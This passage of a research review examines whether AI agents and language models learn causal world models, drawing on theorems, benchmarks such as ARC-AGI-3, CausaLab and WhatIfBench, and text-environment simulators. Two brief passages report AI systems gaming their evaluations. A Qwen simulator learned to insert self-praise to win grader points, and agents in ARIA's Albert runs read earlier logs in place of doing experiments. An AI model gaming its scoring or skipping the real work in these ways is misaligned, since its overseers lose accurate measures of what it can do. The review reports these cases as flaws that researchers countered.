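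This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because making good decisions under every intervention already requires knowledge about interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that a robust agent must have that knowledge, not that any particular training will supply it. They point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model, or become robust in this sense, if its training data do not determine the model. Together, the two theorems imply that an agent trained on the coin records alone can do well under do(X = 1) only by luck or because it started with the right assumptions.

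A learner can gain causal knowledge without acting if it has data from changed conditions. Suppose it knows that flu has become more common, that nothing else has changed, and that more people are coughing. It can infer that flu causes coughing, rather than the reverse, without having infected anyone.

The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not change the agent's environment, which excludes most of what a robot does. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions do change their environment.

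### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume that

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in
- the agent can eventually get from any state to any other
- the probabilities of what follows each action never change
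- there are at least two actions, and the agent does not choose between them at random.

A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must reach every goal of this kind with at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. With δ = 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, its choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

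|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The researchers obtain the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door with probability P. We tell it to press the button 100 times and achieve one of two results: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must commit to one result with its first move. Nothing it does afterwards affects how often the door opens, so it can only choose the more likely result. As r increases from 0 to 100, a perfect agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" at about the median number of openings. If it switches at 30, P is about 0.3.

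An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two results are close enough in probability that the mistake keeps it within its permitted failure rate. With more presses, the share that open the door varies less around P, so the agent can choose wrongly over a narrower range of r/n, and the bound on the error in the estimate of P is tighter. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, that error is at most 7 percentage points for n = 101 and 0.7 points for n = 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one would reveal P to within 7 points if it maintained that rate on goals with n = 901.

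The bound is much less informative about rare events. With n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 0.15 percentage points for an accident whose true probability is 0.1%, so the agent could behave as if the accident never happens. This limits the theorem's use for safety, where rare outcomes often matter most.

It also does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the size of the probabilities, since the agent only needs to identify which action is most likely to work.

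In one experiment, agents learned from random movements through an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's premise. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and the average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. So the premise may be stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

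### What "contain" means

Richens and colleagues use "contain" in a weak sense, meaning only that someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's policy. The agent may have no separate part of its network that stores them, and may never use them to predict what would happen. The Othello-GPT experiments showed more than this, because that network did use its internal board. The theorem therefore supports LeCun's claim that capable agents need a world model, but not his claim that engineers must build one in.

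The recovered model also leaves out some causal knowledge. Because the agent sees the whole state, no hidden factor can confound its actions, so the recovered transition probabilities P correctly describe their effects. But suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together when a robot pulls a lever. P does not show whether the lamp switches on the fan or the fan switches on the lamp. The robot can pursue any goal in this room without knowing which, but if somebody removes the lamp, it can no longer predict whether the lever will start the fan. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one.

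*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. It extends the proof to agents that choose at random, as language models usually do, provided that δ is below one half. The proof fails at one half because an agent that knows nothing about P could toss a coin between the two results in every either-or goal and still succeed half as often as the best agent.

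Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough if the agent does not act at random. For example, the robot could choose between getting the door to open three times in a row and getting it to stay shut ten times in a row. These are about equally likely when P is 0.3, so the robot's choice shows whether its estimate of P is above or below roughly 0.3. The error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

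The extension to partial observation is less convincing than it sounds because Cifuentes defines the goals by the true state, even if the agent cannot see it. An agent can therefore reach a goal without noticing. The best strategy in the proof is to make the right first choice and then move at random until the required events happen, however long that takes. The result would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, because in a world where every state looks the same, an agent could be perfect at such goals and know nothing about the world. Cifuentes acknowledges this and suggests that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

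None of these theorems shows that a particular language model contains a world model. Somebody would first have to show that the model comes close enough to the best possible success rate on a family of goals, including strange ones like getting a door to open at most 30 times in 100. Benchmarks cover a small sample of useful tasks, and for most real tasks nobody knows the best possible rate. Real workplaces and websites also change over time and have no fixed list of states. An agent that can experiment may do well on ordinary long tasks by learning the probabilities as it goes, whereas the robot in the proof has to choose before its first press.

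### Learning from other people's experiments

A language model's training text includes reports of interventions, such as drug trials, engineering tests and debugging by changing one line of code at a time. A sentence such as "we set X to 1 a hundred times, and Y was 1 in 52 of them" would settle the coin example for a reader who never set X. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results of an experiment remain experimental results when somebody else reads about them. They make this point against Pearl's claim that systems trained on data are limited to the level of association.

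A learner could pick up the method of experimenting from text and later use it to find out how a new system works, which reading about old experiments does not reveal. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues built systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links each time. An expert program changed each variable in turn, worked out the links, and then chose the best action to raise a target variable. A network learned by copying the expert's actions. In all its training examples, D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

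The researchers then let the network act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It found the link by experimenting and scored close to the maximum. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or relying on correlations. Observing the new system without experimenting was not enough. In a version with ten variables, the network learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had not seen that combination in training.

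Explanations helped when the data were ambiguous. In another task, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not show which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when a different object was unique in each property. Explanations mentioning colour or texture worked the same way. The explanations provided the causal assumption that the data lacked, so wrong explanations would have misled the networks just as effectively.

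Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only by next-token prediction. They described a similar task in words and gave it four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties mattered. Chinchilla could then discover by experiment that the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar properties. This is evidence that a model can learn to use experiments from next-token training, but not that it will use them unprompted. Chinchilla is several generations old. Later models also learn from the results of their own actions, and Lampinen and colleagues expected such learning to make causal strategies more robust.

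The experiments had few variables, a short list of possible actions, and an expert with no hidden information. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work by Pedro Ortega and others showing that copying can fail when the expert knows something the learner does not, as the doctors in the ward did. The learner may then treat its own action as evidence about the hidden fact. For example, it may infer that a patient is severely ill because it has just prescribed the treatment.

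The content of the demonstrations may matter more than whether a model receives a causal graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, a 2026 study of several agents acting together, compared world models with and without the true graph. When the models could observe everything and had the same data, the graph did not change their errors in unfamiliar conditions. It helped when part of the state was hidden or the layout changed. Interventions in the training data helped the models generalise to larger groups of agents.

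### Training on simulated causal systems

Another way to give a passive learner causal knowledge is to invent millions of systems whose causes are known. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, did this for tables of data like the hospital records. Do-PFN is a prior-data fitted network, a transformer that takes a whole dataset as its input and makes predictions about it without further training. Each training step works as follows:

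1. A program draws a random structural causal model.
2. It runs the model to produce a table of ordinary records.
3. It sets the treatment from outside for some new cases and computes what happens to them.
4. The network receives the table, a new case's features before treatment and the chosen treatment, and predicts the outcome.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log q(outcome | do(treatment), features, table), where q is the probability it gave to the true outcome.

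The network has 7.3 million parameters and took 48 hours to train on one graphics card. The team tested it on more than 1,000 synthetic datasets from six kinds of causal structure, some with hidden variables. Although it was not given the causal graph, it performed about as well as methods that were, and significantly better than standard regression and common methods for estimating causal effects.

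This does not refute the causal hierarchy theorem either. Suppose that among the training systems that fit the coin records, half have a common cause and half a direct effect. The best prediction for do(X = 1) is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%, and adding more coin records does not change it. If nine in ten of those systems had a direct effect, the best prediction would be 95%. The knowledge missing from the records comes from the choice of simulators, known as the prior. Robertson and colleagues prove that their training leads towards the best prediction for their prior, but state that this does not make every causal effect recoverable.

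A good network should therefore show when the records do not determine the answer. Do-PFN predicts a distribution of outcomes, which in its developers' tests reflected the extra uncertainty in such cases. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) is too harsh on Do-PFN when it criticises all earlier causal networks of this type for giving a single estimate with no sign of whether to trust it. But for a yes-or-no outcome, Do-PFN's distribution is just one number. A prediction of 75% could mean that the treatment works for three patients in four, or that the records do not show whether it works for half of them or all.

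*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) handles this problem by training only on systems in which the records determine the effect. The network can then give definite answers, but a user has to know that the real system also meets this condition. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) instead allows hidden confounding up to a strength that the user specifies. This seems more realistic for data like the ward records, although the user still has to judge how strong the confounding could be.

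The range of simulators also matters. *CAFE* (2026) reports that a network trained only on systems where the adjustment formula works can be less accurate on others. In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a newer network predicted the effects of interventions better than every method it was compared with, even without the causal graph. Adding the true graph improved its predictions of intervention effects and counterfactuals but not of ordinary records. The theory implies this, because models with different causal relationships can predict the same records.

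Simulators can also supply data that no trial could, by running the same patient with and without treatment while keeping background factors the same. CausalPFN, another network from 2025, learned from real and synthetic tables in which the expected outcome of each treatment was known. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), both it and Do-PFN saw only one outcome per simulated case, and so treat a patient's outcomes with and without treatment as unrelated. A network trained on both outcomes can estimate the treatment's effect more efficiently, but for a real patient, the relation between the two outcomes still comes from the prior.

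The main weakness of this research is the lack of real-world tests. *Use What You Know* (2026) notes that Do-PFN and similar networks had relatively simple priors and were evaluated only on small synthetic or partly synthetic causal benchmarks. Success on these benchmarks shows that a network can learn causal inference for systems like those its designers imagined, but not that hospitals or economies resemble those systems.

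*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) applied the idea to language models. The researchers had language models write structural causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time, and ran the programs to get correct answers to causal questions. Training on programs about meaningless variables improved a model's answers about medical systems it had not seen, including systems described in ordinary language. The trained models also did better than larger models from the same family that had not had this training. But each question came with a full description of the causes, so the models learned to work out the consequences of known mechanisms, not to discover unknown ones.

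### What would settle the dispute

The mathematics is undisputed. Language models and networks like Do-PFN learn from more than recorded associations, but it is unclear how far this extra knowledge applies to systems that nobody has described or simulated for them.

Researchers could test this by giving a model the hospital records from before a randomised trial and asking it to predict the result. They would use only trials that finished after the model's training data ended. The most useful trials would be those like the ward example, where the raw association suggests the opposite of the true effect. The model should also make a prediction without the records, to show how much of its accuracy comes from text about similar drugs. If it consistently predicted such trials better than standard statistical methods, it would be hard to argue that acting is necessary for useful causal knowledge.

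To find out where a language model's causal knowledge comes from, a developer could train two models on the same text, but remove reports of experiments and causal explanations from one model's copy. If Lampinen and colleagues are right, the model trained on the filtered text should be much worse at predicting the effects of new interventions. The test would be expensive at full scale and the filtering imperfect, but small models might be enough to show a difference.

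Invented systems like the two coin models would test whether an AI model can identify causal questions that its data cannot answer. Given only the records, it should give a range for how often Y would equal 1 under do(X = 1), from half the time to always, and propose setting X as the experiment. A confident single figure would be a guess from its prior, even if it were correct.

Researchers could then use the either-or goals to measure what acting adds. They would put a language model in an environment whose probabilities they know, recover its estimates of them from its choices, and repeat this after training it there with reinforcement learning. If the estimates became more accurate, the model would have learned something about the environment that it had not learned from text. If its success rate rose but the estimates did not improve, it would have learned which actions to take without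 learning much more about their effects.

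## What tests of causal reasoning show about current language models

A language model can answer that smoking causes cancer because thousands of texts say so, whether or not it could have inferred this from data. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues made this a general criticism of large language models in their paper *Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal*.

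Two benchmarks from the same year were designed to test reasoning instead of memory. In CLadder, a model is given a short story with the relevant probabilities and answers a yes-or-no question from one of Pearl's three levels. In Corr2Cause, it is given a list of which variables are correlated and has to judge whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other, and there are no hidden causes, then A must be a cause of C. If C caused A instead, A and B would be correlated through C.

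Questions like this give the model the variables and the evidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CausaLab* that such tests don't rule out that the model is merely parroting, because it may be able to pass them using memorised facts or verbal cues. Both sets of questions have also been public for three years, so a high score in late 2026 could come partly from training on them.

In another test, from *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models answer a question, then a version with one thing changed, then a version with the change reversed. The third answer should match the first. On school mathematics problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues read as a sign of memorised answers. This is weak evidence about the leading models, since the team tested only small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B. A model could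 also pass by copying its first answer.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 small puzzle games built around worlds that no text describes, where memorised answers are of little use. Anyone can play 25 of the games, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are reserved for a competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to submit a move. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing games. Each game opens with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player should have learned by then. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of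 them finished every level.

To do well, an agent has to learn by acting what each action does in each situation, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The score for a completed level is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a typical successful human player needed and a is the number the agent used. There is a small bonus for beating the human figure. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the test stops an agent after five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

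OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance. In March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%.

### What went wrong in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize used AI coding agents to compare each model's reasoning with a correct strategy, and a person checked the findings.

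Most often, a language model identified what an action did but failed to fit it into a model of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two to copy a target picture, which required turning the container the right way and then dipping it.

A model could win a level without a correct account of its rules. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions even though it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. The taxi networks that failed on detours had a similar weakness.

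The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. Of all the failures, this one best fits the charge that language models parrot their training data, because the models relied on rules from familiar games when the evidence in front of them pointed to different ones. Opus quickly adopted false theories, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but did not act on it.

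### From below 1% to 100%

Part of the problem was memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the test's harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, had limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages too. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. Some of the failures from the spring may have had the same cause, because it is hard for a model to learn from the result of a move when its reasons for making that move have been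 deleted.

ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. It has since decided to report results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, including hidden reasoning that carries over from one move to the next.

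The difference is large. The last column below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not specify which harness was used. The Standard scores for models released since October come from Faisal's (2026) *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's annual results.

| Model | Released (2026) | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
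| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal confirms that GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon got their near-perfect scores with the Provider Adapter, and Claude presumably got its 97.7% the same way. Claude leads with the Standard harness, but no model in the table comes close to 100% with it. None of the official scores come from the 25 public games, because the foundation excludes those easier games from its leaderboard.

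Better memory cannot explain the whole rise. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with its memory intact. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on harder games while relying only on its own notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, where the lowest score came from a run with reasoning effort set to none, and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness. In its maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

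Astra's notes show part of how it did this. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test, it could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to model the guards' patrols and a third to compare its predictions with what happened. Those programs amount to a world model in the strict sense, and Astra wrote them during the game. A language model that can write a world model when it needs one may not have to contain one already, as LeCun's critics argue language models do.

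A smaller model can do much the same with enough help. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open Chinese model, compressed to fit on a single graphics card, as a coding agent. The agent tried a few moves at a time to test a hypothesis, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The test games did not change the model's parameters, although one submission used a version given extra reinforcement learning beforehand. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design choices.

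Most smaller models without such a system score below 10%. In October and November, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 2.8%, Inkling 2 Small 2.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%. The last two had solved about 80% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark where the model is given examples and only has to infer the rule. Finding a rule by experiment seems to be a separate skill, though some of the difference may again come from the harness. Size does not fully explain the scores either, since Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 35% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 72%.

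Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. During one test, Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's colour code without being given it. To make this harder, the foundation designed the private games to be unlike the public ones, but a company could still generate thousands of its own grid games. A model trained on them would still have to discover the rules of each new game, but it would have learned how to experiment, much as the small networks of Lampinen and colleagues did. That skill might not extend far beyond grid games. The foundation's test of a specially built harness showed how narrow such gains can be. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

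Comparisons with people should take cost into account. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus bonuses. Higher spending does not explain the rise in scores, because the best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098 and scored far lower.

The games also make causal reasoning easier. They are deterministic, so a single trial can establish what an action does in a given situation. The agent also chooses every action itself, which rules out confounding like that in the hospital ward. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how well a model learns from its own interventions, not what it can learn from records of other people's choices.

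### Right predictions from the wrong causes

A player can win a game with a partly mistaken idea of how it works, as Opus did. CausaLab, released in May 2026, checks for this by scoring an agent's causal beliefs separately from its success. Each episode is set in an invented laboratory containing crystals with properties such as temperature, conductivity and resonance frequency. A hidden structural causal model with three to seven variables, drawn at random for each episode, determines how the properties affect one another. The agent sees a few earlier measurements and can then experiment on one crystal. It must then predict a second crystal's resonance frequency from its other properties, and state the causal graph and the equation for frequency.

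An experiment in CausaLab is slightly weaker than Pearl's do(x). For a property X with causes p, the agent sets the base value v in

X = v + Σ w·p

where the weights w measure how strongly each cause affects X. The causes go on acting, as they would if someone turned up the heating in a room that also gets sunlight.

With six variables, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes when it could only observe. But its causal graphs scored only 0.47 on a measure that equals 1 when a graph includes every real link and no false ones. When the model could also run experiments, it predicted correctly in 80% of episodes and its graphs scored 0.80.

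As with the two coin models, different causes can fit the same records. If frequency depends only on temperature, an agent that knows a crystal's temperature can predict its frequency without knowing whether conductivity raises temperature or the other way round. Predicting what happens when somebody changes the conductivity is harder because it requires knowing which one causes the other. CausaLab's final question is the easier kind. It asks for a crystal's frequency given its other properties, without changing any of them. The 92% therefore does not measure how well the model would predict the effect of an action, and the graph score is a better guide to that.

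Experiments helped less when somebody else had designed them. Yang and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a well-chosen series of interventions and their results. With four variables, its predictions improved from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. A learner can in principle work out causes from other people's experiments, as Lampinen and colleagues argued, but GPT-5-mini seems to have used the results only as extra data for fitting the frequency equation.

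Agents also stopped experimenting too early. In systems of four and five variables, they left about half of their experiments unused, in both failed and successful episodes. Failed episodes tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted measurements the agent had already made. Telling the agent to check its hypothesis against its data before answering raised accuracy in the four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

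The samples are small, with at most 50 causal systems per setting and one run each, so the difference between 92% and 80% is about six episodes. The gap between the two graph scores is much larger and harder to explain by chance. Even GPT-5.2-high got only 64% of predictions right with seven variables, but OpenAI has since released several newer models, including GPT-6.2.

### Discovering the laws of invented worlds

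ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026) reported a similar test with richer worlds and fewer restrictions. ARIA built an agent called Albert from several copies of a language model, in which one proposed hypotheses, another decided which to test, and a third carried out the experiment. Albert worked in five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had three to six instruments and about five hidden rules. ARIA made the rules differ from those on Earth so that textbook knowledge would mislead Albert more than it helped. Albert had up to 24 hours to find the rules.

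With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one of the causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the causal relationships but only two of the chemistry rules. In the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and no model that ARIA tested found all five.

GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 that spring, could clearly discover unfamiliar rules by experiment under some conditions. Albert kept a log of its experiments and a summary of what it had learned, used a separate step to propose several hypotheses, and lost no points for extra experiments. This supports OpenAI's view that the low scores on the games came partly from how the test was set up.

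ARIA's scoring was generous, however, because it counted only the best of each model's three runs in each world. A model with a 30% chance of solving a world in any one run would solve it at least once in three runs 66% of the time. Language models graded the theories, and people checked only some of the grades. In the fuller write-up, *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) acknowledge that a model does not lose points for false rules. A model that finds three rules and states two false ones can score the same as one that finds three and reports uncertainty about the rest. This matters for predicting the effects of actions, because an agent would also use the false rules to plan.

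Some of Albert's early runs were also compromised because agents that could see the logs of earlier attempts sometimes read them instead of doing experiments. ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another before it could count a result as a discovery.

### What-if questions without a known answer

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions like "What would have happened if smartphones had never caught on?", which no experiment can answer. The team collected them from sources such as the *xkcd What If* site, an alternate history forum and Quora. About half concern science and engineering, and most of the rest concern history and society.

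The benchmark has no correct answers to compare against, so it grades the explanation. GPT-5.4 first turns each answer into a graph of claims joined by causal links. It then checks whether the answer's text supports each link, and the process score is the share of links that pass. It also scores the answer out of ten on a list of requirements specific to the question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two scores.

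GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models with 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11%. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault in every model was a causal gap, where the answer states a consequence without adequately explaining how it would come about. Models did better on science and engineering than on history and society. For example, GPT-5.5's process score was 73% in science and engineering but 57% in history and society.

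GPT-5.5's process score of 64.62% reflects how clearly its answers stated causal links, not the share of questions it got right. A link passes if the text states it clearly, even if it is false. For example, an answer claiming that people would have walked less without smartphones because they would have had no maps would get credit for that link, whether or not it is true. An expert who left out an obvious step would lose credit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the process score does not measure whether the causal claims are true.

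The grader also makes mistakes. People who audited its graphs judged about 90% of the links valid, so some of the missing marks may reflect the grader's errors in reading the answer. Its final scores correlated at 0.83 with human judgements, compared with 0.94 between human judges. This agreement suggests that the weaker models do write explanations with more gaps. But a model could improve its score considerably by spelling out its reasoning, without getting better at predicting what would happen.

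### How far the newest models have come

By November, the leading language models could discover the rules of the private ARC-AGI-3 games and plan with them more efficiently than most people, even though no text contained those rules. The claim that language models only parrot their training text therefore no longer holds in general. It may still hold when a model cannot experiment and has to rely on that text.

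Scores still depend on the harness. Without its developer's memory features, Claude Fable 5.2 loses about 16 points on the games, GPT-6.2 about 30 and Gemini 4 Argon about 48. A company that builds an agent on one of these models could reintroduce some of the failures seen in the spring by deleting too much of the agent's history.

It is not known whether the newest models still stop experimenting early or predict well from a mistaken causal graph, because CausaLab's results end with GPT-5.2, and those from Albert and WhatIfBench end with GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is a reason to expect better results, but not on stopping early. The games reward a player for acting as soon as it knows enough to win, while CausaLab's agents failed because they settled on a theory too soon. Training a model to solve games in as few moves as possible could even make it more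 likely to stop experimenting early. Running GPT-6.2 through CausaLab would be a cheap way to find out, since an episode with six variables allows only 20 experiments.

None of the newer tests includes confounded records like those from the hospital ward. A model that recommends a treatment or a price from such records has to detect that the data may not be enough to determine the effect of that choice, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is no evidence that it will.

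## How well language models simulate software, web and text environments

For one of its games, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to predict what would happen next. An agent using a website or a computer terminal can instead use a language model to predict what will appear after the next click or command. Language models suit this job because the agent's observations are already text, or software can turn them into text. The environments in this section are also simpler than most real settings because only the agent acts in them. A shop is harder to predict when other customers can buy the last item.

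WebDreamer, an early example from 2024, prompts GPT-4o to describe the page that would follow each possible click, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text. It then scores short imagined sequences before the agent clicks. The survey *World Models* reports that this substantially improved results on web tasks over agents that only react to the current page. Short descriptions of what would change worked about as well as predicting the page's full code, but only for short plans. GPT-4o had no special training for the task, so its forecasts depended on what it had already learned about websites.

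### Predicting the next response

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately language models predict the results of actions in five text environments. The model received the history of actions and the environment's responses, plus a new action. It had to predict the next response and whether the task was now complete, and a prediction counted as correct only if both parts matched exactly.

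The researchers also fine-tuned two small open models, training them further on records from these environments. Most of the records came from a GPT-4o agent, which produced 40,000 runs in each of the first three environments below and 70,000 in WebShop. For StableToolBench, the researchers used 160,000 public examples of single tool calls.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
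|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| StableToolBench (calls to online tools) | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The fine-tuned model has only 7 billion parameters, so training in the environment mattered more here than size or general ability. In the first two environments, the predictor also had the help of a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The Claude model dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better, but the study does not show by how much.

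Exact-match scoring understates how well the prompted models predict the results of actions. GPT-5 scored 35% on ALFWorld without examples and 67% with three. Three examples can teach a model little about kitchens, but they show how ALFWorld's responses are worded. In TextWorld, several descriptions can fit the same state, but only one counts as correct.

Some details are impossible to predict and also don't matter. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of software environment, including terminals, web browsers and Android phones. Its benchmark sorts the content of each response by how closely a prediction has to match:

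- The result of a calculation or the contents of a file the agent has read must match exactly.
- The version number of software that was already installed only has to be plausible.
- A timestamp or process number only has to have a valid form and value, so 42731 is as good as the real 18204.

Another language model scores the simulator's predictions against the real responses. This is fairer than requiring an exact match but easier to exploit. During training, the simulator learned to add praise for itself to its predictions, such as a remark that an operation had "completed successfully", because this raised its score. The team countered this partly by using programs to check some of the answers.

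A prediction can also be nearly right and still be useless to an agent. The survey by Li and colleagues describes predicted shop pages that closely resemble the real page but omit the product the agent is looking for. If a predicted page included the product, the agent would click correctly even if the wording were quite different. A better test than resemblance is whether the agent would choose the same next action after seeing the predicted page as after seeing the real one.

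### Replaying simulated plans

*From Word to World* comes close to such a test. An agent carries out a whole task inside the world model, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. "Real" here means the original benchmark program, so WebShop is still not an actual shop. The consistency ratio is

success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when the agent works in the real environment

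These are the results for GPT-4o as the agent and the fine-tuned Qwen model as the world model:

| Environment | Success in the real environment | Success inside the world model | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 58.0% | 55.9% | 57.4% | 0.99 |
| SciWorld | 35.0% | 37.6% | 31.4% | 0.90 |
| TextWorld | 98.8% | 100% | 96.5% | 0.98 |
| WebShop | 29.4% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 0.56 |

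In WebShop, GPT-4o bought a suitable product in 29.4% of tasks when it used the real environment. The actions it planned in the world model succeeded in only 16.5% of tasks when replayed in the real environment, or 56% as often. Across all seven agents, plans made in the world model kept 96% of the real success rate in ALFWorld and 67% in WebShop.

Most of the errors in simulating WebShop came from its search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to almost 1. The model could predict what the buttons do but not what the shop had in stock. An agent can easily avoid this problem by running the real search, which changes nothing in the shop, and simulating only the steps after it.

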